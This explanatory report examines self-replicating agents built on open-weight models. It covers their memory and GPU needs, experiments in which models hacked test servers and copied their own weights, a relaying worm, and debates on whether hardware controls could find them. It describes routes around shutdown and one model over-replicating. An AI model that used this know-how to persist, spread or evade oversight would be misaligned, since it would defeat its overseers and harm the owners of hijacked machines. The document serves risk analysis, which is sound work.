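# Compute footprint and detectability of self-sustaining agents built on open-weight models

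## What an agent on a released model needs in order to keep running

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of trained numbers (also called parameters) that turn input text into output text. Anyone can download, alter and run the weights. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. An agent is a model run in a loop by software that lets it issue commands, use tools and act on the results. A self-sustaining agent keeps itself running, and may copy itself, without a person or company supplying machines or money.

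The largest commercial models, some of which may exceed 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that this makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down. A small open-weight model may have only a few billion parameters, and no company controls where it runs. Whether anyone could find an agent built on such a model depends largely on its compute footprint, meaning the processors, memory, electricity, money and network traffic it uses.

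### The parts

A working agent of this kind consists of:

- the weights, a file of anything from a few to several hundred gigabytes, inert by itself;
- inference software, which loads the weights into memory and produces text one token at a time (a token is the unit a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word);
- a harness, the software around the model that feeds it context and carries out its commands;
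- stored instructions, meaning the text that sets the agent's task, along with any notes it has saved;
- a machine with enough memory, and electricity to run it;
- a network connection;
- money to rent the machine, or stolen access to somebody else's.

An agent's components, from its model weights to its stored instructions, are all files. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models broke into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installed all of these files there. The copies then answered queries on their own. The largest model's weights came to about 119 GB, while the text that distinguishes one agent from another can take up 50 KB, less than a two-millionth as much.

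The harness matters more than its size suggests. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to store the agent's memory. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) around an unmodified open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip used for most inference. Models of that size tend to repeat failed attempts and lose facts they found earlier. The harness stored findings at three levels of detail, looked up technical facts the model lacked, and split every decision into several calls to the model, including one to plan, one to check the plan against past failures, and one to act. Guan and colleagues credit the harness with making up for much of the small model's missing knowledge. But the extra calls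 use more tokens, and the added running time offsets some of the benefit of using a smaller model.

A model whose weights are stored on the local disk can generate tokens without a network connection. But the agent needs a connection to reach anything beyond its own machine, including to earn money, receive information and spread.

### Why withdrawing the model does not stop it

A download site distributes a model's weights but does not run the model. If Hugging Face, a public site that hosts open-weight models, deleted a model, every machine that already had the weights could keep using it. Air and colleagues found that in most successful runs, the agent copied the weights to the new machine directly from the one it was already on, and the resulting copy had no outside dependencies. In a smaller share, the agent worked out that the same model was publicly available and downloaded it from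 Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this. Deleting the public file would have blocked only those downloads.

Unlike a released model's weights, a commercial model's weights stay on the company's servers. The company handles every request and can refuse it or close the account.

### Three arrangements and what each depends on

A self-contained agent carries its own weights and runs them on the machine it occupies, so it needs a machine with enough memory and little else. Since no copy relies on any other, defenders have to find all of them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) makes the same point, that there is no central place to shut such a replicator off. A model can also be split across several machines too weak to hold it alone, but then all the pieces must be reachable at once.

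A relayed agent keeps only its harness and instructions on the machine it occupies and sends its queries to a model on another hacked machine. Guan and colleagues' worm used this arrangement to reach devices with no GPU. Copies on those devices forwarded their reasoning to copies on GPU machines, and if one GPU machine became overloaded or dropped out, the requests moved to another. If every GPU machine were disabled, the copies on the other devices could not reason until one of them gained access to a new GPU machine, so Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling "any subset" of the hacked machines would not neutralise the worm is too strong if taken literally. The GPU machines therefore matter more to a defender than the others, and a small device that holds no weights still has to communicate constantly with one that does.

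An instructions-only agent copies its text files and pays a commercial provider for access to a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay of March 2026, describes this case using OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents. Copying 50 KB takes about a second, and according to the essay, the technical side of starting the new copy is well within the reach of current models. The agent is vulnerable because it depends on other people's services. The model provider can block its calls, the hosting company can switch off its server, and a payment firm can freeze its funds. But someone has to notice the agent first, and from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

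The agent could also switch to another model supplier. *persona self replication experiment*, a post from April 2026, argues that if the agent is best thought of as a persona, it doesn't need to take weights along and only has to find a model that can run it faithfully enough. Once that model is an open-weight one on a hacked or rented machine, the agent has become relayed or self-contained, and the provider can no longer shut it off. Across the three arrangements, the less an agent keeps on its own machine, the more outsiders can cut it off.

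### Persisting, replicating, and tending to replicate

Keeping one copy running and making more copies are separate abilities. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining model weights, replicating onto new computers, and persistence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, reported that the leading models at the time were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access.

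Agents have since become much better at copying themselves, but their ability to keep running has been tested much less. Air and colleagues ended their longest unaided chain after three copies, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Guan and colleagues ran their worm for seven days at a time, but on a network with no active defences, and they deliberately left out features that would make it harder to remove. Neither experiment shows whether an agent could survive months of restarts, unpaid bills and owners cleaning their machines. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes measuring the two abilities separately, first testing whether an agent can stay active for, say, a week, and then whether it can create further copies.

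The abilities interact, since a population of agents can outlast its individual members if surviving copies break back into machines that someone has cleaned. The abilities also leave different traces. An agent that stays put has a steady footprint and sends no weights, whereas one that carries its weights to new machines has to move gigabytes each time.

The ability to replicate also differs from the tendency to do so. Air and colleagues measured ability by telling models to replicate, though the largest Qwen model still refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure tendency by putting models in charge of an overloaded online service and counting how many copies of the service each one launched. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but only Qwen launched more copies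 than the job required, which it did every time. This result separates ability from tendency, but it is weak evidence about any urge to survive, because adding copies was the normal way to do the job and the agents had permission.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its tendency to spread, either by training away its refusals or by instructing it to do so. The model needs the same hardware whether a person or the model itself initiates the spreading.

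### How much memory a model takes

One formula gives the approximate size of any model:

$$\text{memory for weights (bytes)} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB of memory. At 4 bits each, they take up 13.5 GB. The model also needs working memory for its context, the text it is currently taking into account.

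Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, far too few to cover the range of the original weights, so the usual method divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale factor for each group. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) uses a typical version, in which each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7 and two weights share a byte. If a group's scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.093 is stored as 5 and read back as 0.10. The scales also take up space. One 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, the case described in *Towards Green AI* (2026), adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the 27-billion-parameter model to 14.3 GB.

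| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

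The figures from the formula are minimums. In *FAIR-Calib* (2026), 4-bit quantisation made five small models 3.1 to 3.2 times smaller, rather than the ideal 4 times, because scales, buffers and the inference software also occupy memory. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reported peak memory use of 20.5 GB for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits and 53.6 GB for Llama-3.1-70B. In these three cases, actual use was roughly a quarter to a half above the formula's result.

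Quantisation reduces quality, usually only slightly. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 family, in which one 8-bit format lost nothing measurable, another lost 1 to 3%, and 4-bit weights often did as well as 8-bit ones. In the Finnish hospital tests, going from 16 to 4 bits reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 94.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 95.3% to 92.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. But an 8-bit version of the same Llama model scored 65.1%, so the quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. Tests like these mostly score single answers, while an agent has to complete dozens of steps in sequence. If each of 50 steps became 1% less likely to succeed and the agent could not correct any failures, its chance of finishing would fall by about 40%. Real agents do retry, so this is a worst case, but small losses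 on a benchmark may understate the effect on an agent.

The working memory grows with the context because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, to avoid recomputing them. Agents fill their context quickly because the model has to read the output of each command. Air and colleagues blame context overflow for many of the failures in the copying stage. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) describes fitting a 30-billion-parameter model at about 6 bits per weight onto one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. The formula gives 22.5 GB for the weights, which leaves less than 10 GB for the context and everything else.

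### Active parameters and speed

Several models in the table have two parameter counts because they are mixture-of-experts models. Much of the network in such a model consists of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters in total and uses about 10 billion for each token. The memory needed depends on the total, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. In the Finnish measurements, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 61.8 GB at 16 bits, about what the formula gives for 30 billion parameters and ten times what it gives for 3 billion.

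Generation speed depends on the number of active parameters, because the machine has to read every active weight from memory to produce each token. For a single agent, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory's transfer rate divided by the size of the active weights gives a ceiling on tokens per second. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model reads 13.5 GB per token, which limits it to 74 tokens per second on memory that delivers 1,000 GB a second and fewer than 4 on memory that delivers 50 GB a second. A model with 3 billion active parameters reads about 1.5 GB per token and could reach 33 tokens per second on the slower memory. Quantisation helps here only by reducing the amount of data to be read; *QTALE* (2026) points out that the number of operations stays the same.

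The weights don't all have to fit on the graphics card. The 35-billion-parameter model on the 2011 card was still about 10.5 GB after its developers had removed half the experts and quantised the rest, and the card held 6 GB. Ordinary memory can hold the remainder, but the model then runs more slowly. An agent also doesn't need a minimum speed to keep running. At one token per second it still writes 86,400 tokens a day, about 65,000 words, though it may be too slow to earn enough to cover its costs or to react to someone trying to remove it.

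### Control through hardware

Compute-based control means finding or stopping AI through the hardware it runs on, such as by checking cloud customers, registering large clusters, tracking chips or monitoring power use. It is attractive because files are easy to copy and hide, while advanced chips are expensive physical objects that draw power and usually have an owner on record. Such controls commonly measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would provide the same power. Frontier training runs use many thousands of H100s. Air and colleagues ran their largest self-copying model on two H100s and their 27-billion-parameter model on a single A100, an older and slower chip.

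## Three views on whether small agents can be found through their hardware

An agent that runs on one or two chips is hard to catch with hardware controls designed for clusters of thousands. How much this matters is disputed. Some researchers hold that small agents fall below every hardware control, so nobody could find them through their hardware or switch them all off. Several security specialists reply that such agents would be slow, error-prone and conspicuous, and that ordinary security would catch them. A third view, from a 2024 forum debate, is that an agent needs a great deal of computing power to do serious harm and becomes easier to find as it gathers more.

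### Small agents fall below the controls

Set out as an argument, this view runs:

1. Open-weight models that fit on one graphics card or less are now capable enough to drive a self-sustaining agent.
2. Hardware of that size is common and mostly untracked, and an agent that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to buy or rent any.
3. Controls on computing hardware look for large clusters, big cloud customers and shipments of advanced chips.
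4. Each copy of the agent can run without the others.

It follows that hardware controls won't register the agent and that no single action will stop every copy.

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, come closest to accepting the whole argument. They tested the assumption that small, free models are too weak to pose a serious hacking threat. Their worm needs "only an open-weight model that can run on a single, local GPU". Because it does its reasoning on the victims' machines, they put the attacker's cost for each further machine at zero, which leaves no purchase or rental for anyone to check. They also expect the supply of usable machines to grow as more consumer devices become able to run language models. They say patching helps less than it used to, because their worm looks for whatever weakness each machine has, whereas a classic worm stops spreading once people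 fix the one flaw it depends on.

They call AI companies' safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm, meaning the refusals, content filters and rate limits that a company applies to models on its own servers. The phrase does not cover cluster registration, chip tracking or power monitoring, none of which the experiment included. It is a reasonable but untested guess, based on the size of the hardware, that these measures would miss the worm too.

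Palisade Research, which ran Air and colleagues' self-copying study, mainly supplies evidence about ability. Within a year, success at the whole process from break-in to working copy rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade's researchers argue that this trend matters more than the current limits. But these commercial models run in data centres, so the trend shows how fast the skill is improving without showing how small a model can have it. Even Palisade's 27-billion-parameter open-weight model ran on a single A100, which is not a card that people keep at home.

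Anthropic's red team, which tests what its own and other companies' models could do if misused, holds this view only in part. The team, which produced Zhou and Freeman's study, agrees that a population of small agents would have no central off switch and expects it to be hard to stamp out. But its evidence comes from two experiments with different models. The team ran a 26-billion-parameter model on cheap TV boxes, while the only open-weight model that spread across a test network was the larger GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the team as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan reports the team's estimate that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

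Before any of these experiments, Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that even restarting every cloud provider would not get rid of a capable self-copying agent. People could download the model and launch it again, or copies could sit idle on local computers, and one surviving copy would be enough to start over. Segerie had no working agent as evidence and was reasoning from how files behave. The experiments have since shown that the copying works, at least against weak targets.

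### Ordinary security catches them anyway

The opposing case combines points from several critics. A model small enough for a home machine is slow and makes mistakes, while one good enough to break into systems reliably is large, and moving it produces a lot of traffic. In both cases the agent behaves like malware, which security staff already know how to look for. Defenders can therefore find small agents, or at least contain them, even if hardware controls miss them.

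Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized Anthropic's spreading test on the first of these points. Nolan quotes him calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers explicitly told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Even under these conditions, he said, the experiment did not demonstrate its headline claim.

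The complaint about passwords is the strongest, because ordinary security is designed to prevent break-ins. Anthropic's team concedes the point. According to Saxton, they describe the results as an upper bound for this reason, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes simplified tests without some of the usual security steps. The complaint about instructions is a good argument against the idea that the models spread of their own accord, but it matters less here, since a criminal could give the same instructions. Kurtzer's points are all reasons to doubt that small agents can spread yet, but they don't show that anybody would notice if one did.

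Two other sceptics do address detection. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade's agents had performed "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". If they are right, existing intrusion-detection tools should work on agents too. Both also stress the model's size. Casanova-Mazet noted that the agent had to copy a weight file of about 119 GB. Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

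This argument is sound for the models it describes, but it weakens quickly for smaller ones. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 13.5 GB, about a ninth of what Palisade's agent had to move. Watkins's example of a model that could not feasibly copy itself was Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest, and Guan and colleagues never suggested that Mythos could. The argument also assumes that somebody is monitoring the network, which is common in companies but rare in households.

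The best evidence that small agents are slow and easy to detect comes from Guan and colleagues, the researchers most worried about them. They report that their worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and that it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. The network had no internal barriers, which they call a worst case, and they expect that even basic segmentation (dividing a network into parts that cannot freely reach one another) would greatly limit the spread. However, the worm was easy to detect partly because they chose not to give it any means of hiding, so their result is weak evidence about an agent designed to hide. They also expect defenders to have less time as hardware and models improve.

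"Slow" needs a number as well. Anthropic's team told Nolan that the count of infected devices would double every few days. If the doubling time were three days and nothing interfered, one device would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two. To hold the number steady, defenders would have to clean roughly a fifth of all infected devices every day:

$$2^{1/3}\,(1-d) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 0.21$$

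Here $d$ is the share cleaned per day, and the calculation assumes the surviving copies keep spreading at the same rate. A company that monitors its machines could probably do this cleaning once it knew what to look for. It is hard to see who would do it for television boxes in private homes, whose owners may not know the devices can be infected. Real growth would also slow as vulnerable devices ran out, so the million illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

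An economic argument also favours the sceptics. Hardware that can run the best models earns its owners a lot of money, so they guard it, notice when somebody else is using it and can afford to wipe it. Agents are left with machines that nobody looks after, most of which can run only small models. Defenders, meanwhile, can use the strongest models available. If one leading model attacks a system and another repairs it, the system should withstand a much weaker attacker. But many systems never receive this treatment. Plenty of hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies run old software and don't check it even for well-known faults. Defenders also have to pay for their computing power, while the agent steals its own.

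### Dangerous agents need too much hardware to hide

The third argument starts from harm rather than from size:

1. An agent of roughly human ability, or slightly above, can do great harm only if it keeps pace with the leading AI companies or operates on a very large scale.
2. Either requires a lot of computing power, and so a lot of money.
3. Operations of that size attract the attention of police, hardware sellers and cloud companies.

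On this view, the most dangerous agents are also the easiest to find, and those that stay small enough to hide do only minor harm.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this case in the comments under Segerie's post. In Segerie's simple model of growth, a GPU rents for a dollar an hour, and an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for a second copy. The two can then pay for more, and the population grows exponentially until something limits it. Ngo replied that such agents would be operating "at the fringes of human society", constantly resisting people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. When another commenter suggested that the agents might command vast amounts of skilled labour, Ngo answered, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are". He thought it would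 be hard to stop agents from earning money by crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

Both of these lines are Ngo's, though they are easy to misattribute because the comments quote one another at length. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, appears in the exchange through Ngo's account of a conversation between them. In that account, Christiano regretted how far people had come to treat autonomous replication as a threat in its own right. Ngo explained that researchers had introduced it mainly as a benchmark, an ability that is easy to measure and tends to rise along with more dangerous ones. Christiano's reported remark is about how people use the tests and doesn't address whether anyone could find a self-sustaining agent.

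Ngo's opponents disputed the claim about payments. One doubted that anyone could control the legal market, which would require policing every sale and rental of servers with eight H100s, a common configuration. Another reported renting three such servers the week before with no identity check. This is a single anecdote from 2024, but it involves 24 data-centre chips, far more than any agent in the experiments used. Both comments suggest that payment controls were possible but mostly absent at the time.

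The most detailed reply to Ngo argued that many graphics cards are untracked, that some countries would adopt looser rules than others, and that a single inference setup uses too little power to stand out. It compared a population of independent agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate completely. But its writer did not expect rogue agents to gain even 5% of the world's GPUs and thought governments could shut them out of most of the supply. The reply concluded only that agents of about human ability "might be difficult to fully shut down". Ngo could accept nearly all of this. When Segerie wrote that people might be stuck permanently with an agent that was "pretty annoying" and would kill some of them, Ngo replied that harm on this scale was very small compared with the benefits of AI.

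The commenters roughly estimated the hardware needed to run a very large model with 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 TB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of graphics memory, so the weights alone need eight servers. The commenters allowed for up to twelve, for a total of 64 to 96 H100s.

They also checked whether the connections between such servers would need to be special. For each token, one server passes about 32 KB of intermediate results to the next. At 1 GB per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, this allows about 30,000 tokens per second, which they halved to 15,000 to be realistic. At that rate, with the model stored at 8 bits and split across 20 servers, the chips would run at roughly a fifth to a quarter of their capacity. The estimate is borderline, and a slower connection would reduce the output further.

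These numbers make Ngo's position harder to apply. If each agent needed 50 tokens per second, 15,000 tokens per second would serve 300 agents at once, all running on a model of the largest class. The 160 H100s required would be expensive and would occupy a data centre, so there would be a bill and an address. But they would be a small fraction of a frontier training cluster, and a control that detects only such clusters would miss them. Ngo's argument therefore depends on checks of ordinary rentals, which are far smaller than those of the largest customers.

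Payment checks also miss agents that steal computing power. One commenter pointed out that agents which are good at hacking could end up with more computing power than the laboratories, because they wouldn't be paying for it. The worm that Guan and colleagues later built ran entirely on hacked machines. Detecting such agents depends on the owners of the hacked machines noticing, which is a matter of ordinary security.

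Agents that are found might also be left alone. Another commenter thought it only about 60% likely that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs. The commenter knew of no law against their existence, and said that removing them would take the cooperation of dozens of countries and that the public might not care much about agents that behaved like small companies. On the related point that agents could go on developing while governments pause the laboratories, Ngo replied that a world able to enforce a pause could also easily hold back rogue agents. This seems plausible for agents in rented data centres but less convincing for agents on home computers, since enforcing a pause on a handful of large companies does not require access to private homes.

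People also disagree about what "great harm" means. Ngo had in mind agents that could threaten human control of the world, and he excluded superintelligent systems, whose escape he agreed would be terrible. A worm that is good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding removal can shut down a hospital without competing with the leading laboratories, and criminals already do severe damage with fixed scripts that involve no AI. Someone who worries about hospitals can therefore accept all of Ngo's claims about rivalling the laboratories and still want to find small agents.

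### Where the views are compatible

These three views are largely compatible. An agent on a home computer may be invisible to every hardware control, as Guan and colleagues' results suggest. Its network traffic may still reveal it to anyone looking for it, as Watkins would expect. And all such agents together may have too little computing power to rival a laboratory, as Ngo argued. A government that believed all three would stop relying on chip tracking to find small agents, fund network security, and keep its hardware controls for large operations.

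The views do conflict over what happens as a population grows. Ngo linked more computing power to easier detection, which works when the power is concentrated in visible things such as servers, bills and buildings. A population on hacked household devices can grow without any one device, bill or building getting bigger, but its performance is much lower. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a thousand such groups, or 15,000 boxes, would produce 390 tokens per second in total. This is less than 3% of the forum estimate for 20 servers, and it comes from a model with a tiny fraction of the parameters. Growth also exposes such a population because each new copy is another that somebody might find and examine, and defenders can learn from one copy what to look for elsewhere.

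The other conflict is about what counts as success. Watkins ranks self-copying agents below ransomware and stolen passwords, so keeping their number low would presumably satisfy him. Segerie wanted none left, arguing that the copies that survive each clean-up will tend to be the best at surviving. Evidence about detection rates can't settle this by itself, because a method that finds 95% of copies would work very well for limiting damage but would still leave the survivors that worry Segerie.

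### The questions that divide them

Evidence could settle most of the rest, and it comes down to five questions.

- **How small can a working agent be?** If it takes a model of GLM-5.2's class, most household devices are out of reach for now. Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model control of three devices at home, on a small computer with 4 GB of memory, and it switched on a garage light that does not exist. There is a lot of room between that model and GLM-5.2.
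- **What must it spend?** Rented machines leave payment records and customer accounts. Stolen ones don't, but their owners can switch them off at any time. If stolen machines prove too unreliable to live on, Ngo's point about payments regains much of its force.
- **What must it send?** Casanova-Mazet's objection depends on how large an agent's weight transfers and model queries are next to the video and software updates that already fill home connections.
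- **What do hardware controls register?** The forum debate offered one anecdote about renting servers, and the worm experiments did not include any such controls. An answer requires the actual thresholds and the actual rules for cloud customers.
- **What does other detection achieve?** The Toronto worm made no attempt to hide and faced no active defenders, so neither its noisiness nor its success shows how a real contest would go.

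## The smallest models and graphics cards that have done the work

The first tests of whether small models could copy themselves, in 2025, did not require them to break into another machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, built 32 agents on different open-weight models, gave each the login details for a second machine and told it to replicate itself there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten tries. The agent running Qwen2.5-14B succeeded three times and the one running Qwen2.5-32B seven times. Pan and colleagues point out that a 14-billion-parameter model fits on a mid-range PC, but they ran their trials on a server with eight A800s, data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory each. *RepliBench*, from the same year, tested the stages of self-replication separately. As Air and colleagues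 summarise it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families of tasks when allowed ten attempts, but nobody had it carry out the stages in sequence. Claude also runs only on company servers, so the result does not show how small an agent could be.

### One or two data-centre cards

Air and colleagues combined the break-in and the copying in May 2026. They wrote four small web applications and planted one easily exploited flaw in each, using types regularly found in real software.

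The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four cover the break-in: finding the web application, obtaining a login, connecting with it, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four cover the copying: locating the model's weights, transferring them, starting the inference software on the target, and getting an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered. The table gives the results for the first of the four targets, excluding runs in which the model refused.

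| Model | Cards (80 GB each) | Runs | Gained full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, but it greatly raises the biggest model's success rate, which is 9 in 124 (7%) when every run is counted.

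The smallest model, with 27 billion parameters, did best, but the results don't show that smaller models are better. There were so few runs that the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at about 22% to 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model and 10% to 33% for the 122-billion one. The 27-billion model is also from a newer generation and used a different harness. A safer reading is that going from two H100s to one A100 did not measurably reduce performance.

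The two 35-billion-parameter models make a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and ran on the same card. The older one gained full control in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a copy. Its successor gained control in 25 of 31 runs and produced four copies, so the improvement came from the model. A graphics card that is too small for a working agent one year may therefore be large enough the next.

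The number of active parameters may matter too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has only about 3 billion and is better suited to slow household memory than the 27-billion model. It was better at breaking in but much worse at copying itself afterwards. It produced a working copy in 4 of the 25 runs where it gained full control, against 16 of 28 for the 27-billion model. Most of its failures came right after the break-in, including 15 runs where the agent did not start the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. The 27-billion model transferred the weights in 27 of 28 runs but failed to start the inference software in 11 of those. This is only one comparison, with few runs.

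Air and colleagues tested whether copies of a model could keep copying themselves. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three had an A100 and the last had an H100. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each break-in used a different weakness. Each step took about 54 minutes on average.

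One successful chain is too few to give a success rate. If every step worked a third of the time, as in the single-step tests, three in a row would work about once in 27 tries. Results for later steps exist only for the 122-billion-parameter model. The researchers restarted it at each step from a saved copy of the machine that the agent had set up. It succeeded in 9 of 47 runs at the first step, 10 of 114 at the second and 6 of 94 at the third. Each step also had a different target, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were worse at the job.

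The study has several limits, most of which Air and colleagues list. The agent knew where its target was. The targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Each application also held login details for the whole server, which real ones rarely do. Every target needed enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they did not test. However, they used general-purpose harnesses and did no extra training, so a group that worked on either might well get higher rates.

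### A worm that shared two cards among twenty machines

The Toronto worm does not need a GPU on every machine it infects, because it relays queries to the few machines that have one. Guan and colleagues' test network had 33 virtual machines, a mixture of Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, taken from public lists of flaws that attackers use. Five of the 33 counted as GPU machines. The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025, which they quantised but did not otherwise change, and it fitted on a single 80 GB A100. They also used the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB.

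The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found the weakness in 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and launched a copy of itself on 20.4. The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that is the percentage of the 31.3 machines where it found the weakness. The worm gained full control of 70% of all 33 machines. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a percentage of all 33.

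Most single attempts failed. Over the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts on machines, identified the right weakness in 785, gained full control in 346 and launched a copy in 306, or about one attempt in three. Guan and colleagues give a 44% success rate for the break-in stage, which counts only the 785 attempts that identified the weakness. Faulty attack code caused about two thirds of the failures at that stage. The model had usually chosen a sensible approach but got the quoting or the settings wrong. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy.

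The harness also did some of the work that a larger model might have done itself. When the model had to install its own software, it kept making syntax errors, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for packaging and launching a copy. With those tools, 88% of successful break-ins led to a copy. The harness also looked up technical facts, including facts about weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. On three machines with such weaknesses, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Both results suggest that a small model's lack of knowledge offers less protection than it appears to, at least against someone prepared to write a good harness.

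Guan and colleagues wanted to run all 15 experiments at once, so they put their 30 graphics cards in a shared pool outside the test networks. The five GPU machines therefore had no GPUs in them during the worm's seven-day runs. The pool provided two cards per experiment, enough to answer about ten requests at a time. Thirty cards over seven days make 5,040 card-hours, or roughly 16 for each of the 306 copies. This is an upper limit, since some of the cards may have been idle for part of the week. Two cards supplied enough computing power for the worm to break into 23 machines and run about 20 copies, which is a very small amount of hardware by the standards of any control designed for data centres.

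The worm is designed to run entirely on hacked machines, but in the seven-day runs its model ran on the shared pool of the researchers' own cards. Every copy sent its queries back through the copies before it to the machine where the worm had started, and from there to the pool. Switching off that one machine would have cut off all the other copies from the model. The runs are good evidence that a worm using a model of this size can spread through a weakly protected network, but they don't test the claim that the worm has no central point of failure.

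The pool may also explain how the worm grew. The number of infected machines rose at a steady rate and then levelled off, whereas a worm whose copies all contribute equally should grow exponentially at first. Guan and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the worm running out of machines that were easy to infect. We would expect the earlier steady rise if the copies shared a fixed amount of computing power, since each new copy adds a machine to attack from but no extra capacity for reasoning. If so, a worm of this kind grows exponentially only while it keeps capturing GPUs.

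Guan and colleagues tested that step separately by attaching real GPUs to the five machines, giving the agent full access, and asking it to install the model and start a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for an ordinary copy that relied on a model running elsewhere. Getting the inference software to run was a common point of failure, as it was in Air and colleagues' tests of the 27-billion-parameter model.

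Whether a worm would find enough GPUs depends on the network. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They base this on about $472 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 a card. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million. Some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the true number could be lower, though it is certainly in the millions. But most of these GPUs sit in large data centres whose owners watch them closely, and an ordinary office network where 5 of 33 machines have one must be rare. Air and colleagues say the share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs is still small.

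The Toronto model is small enough to run on one GPU but too big for any gaming card. With the model loaded, an 80 GB card had room for about three requests at once and a 96 GB card for about six. Each additional request therefore took roughly 5 GB, which implies that the model and its software take up most of an 80 GB card.

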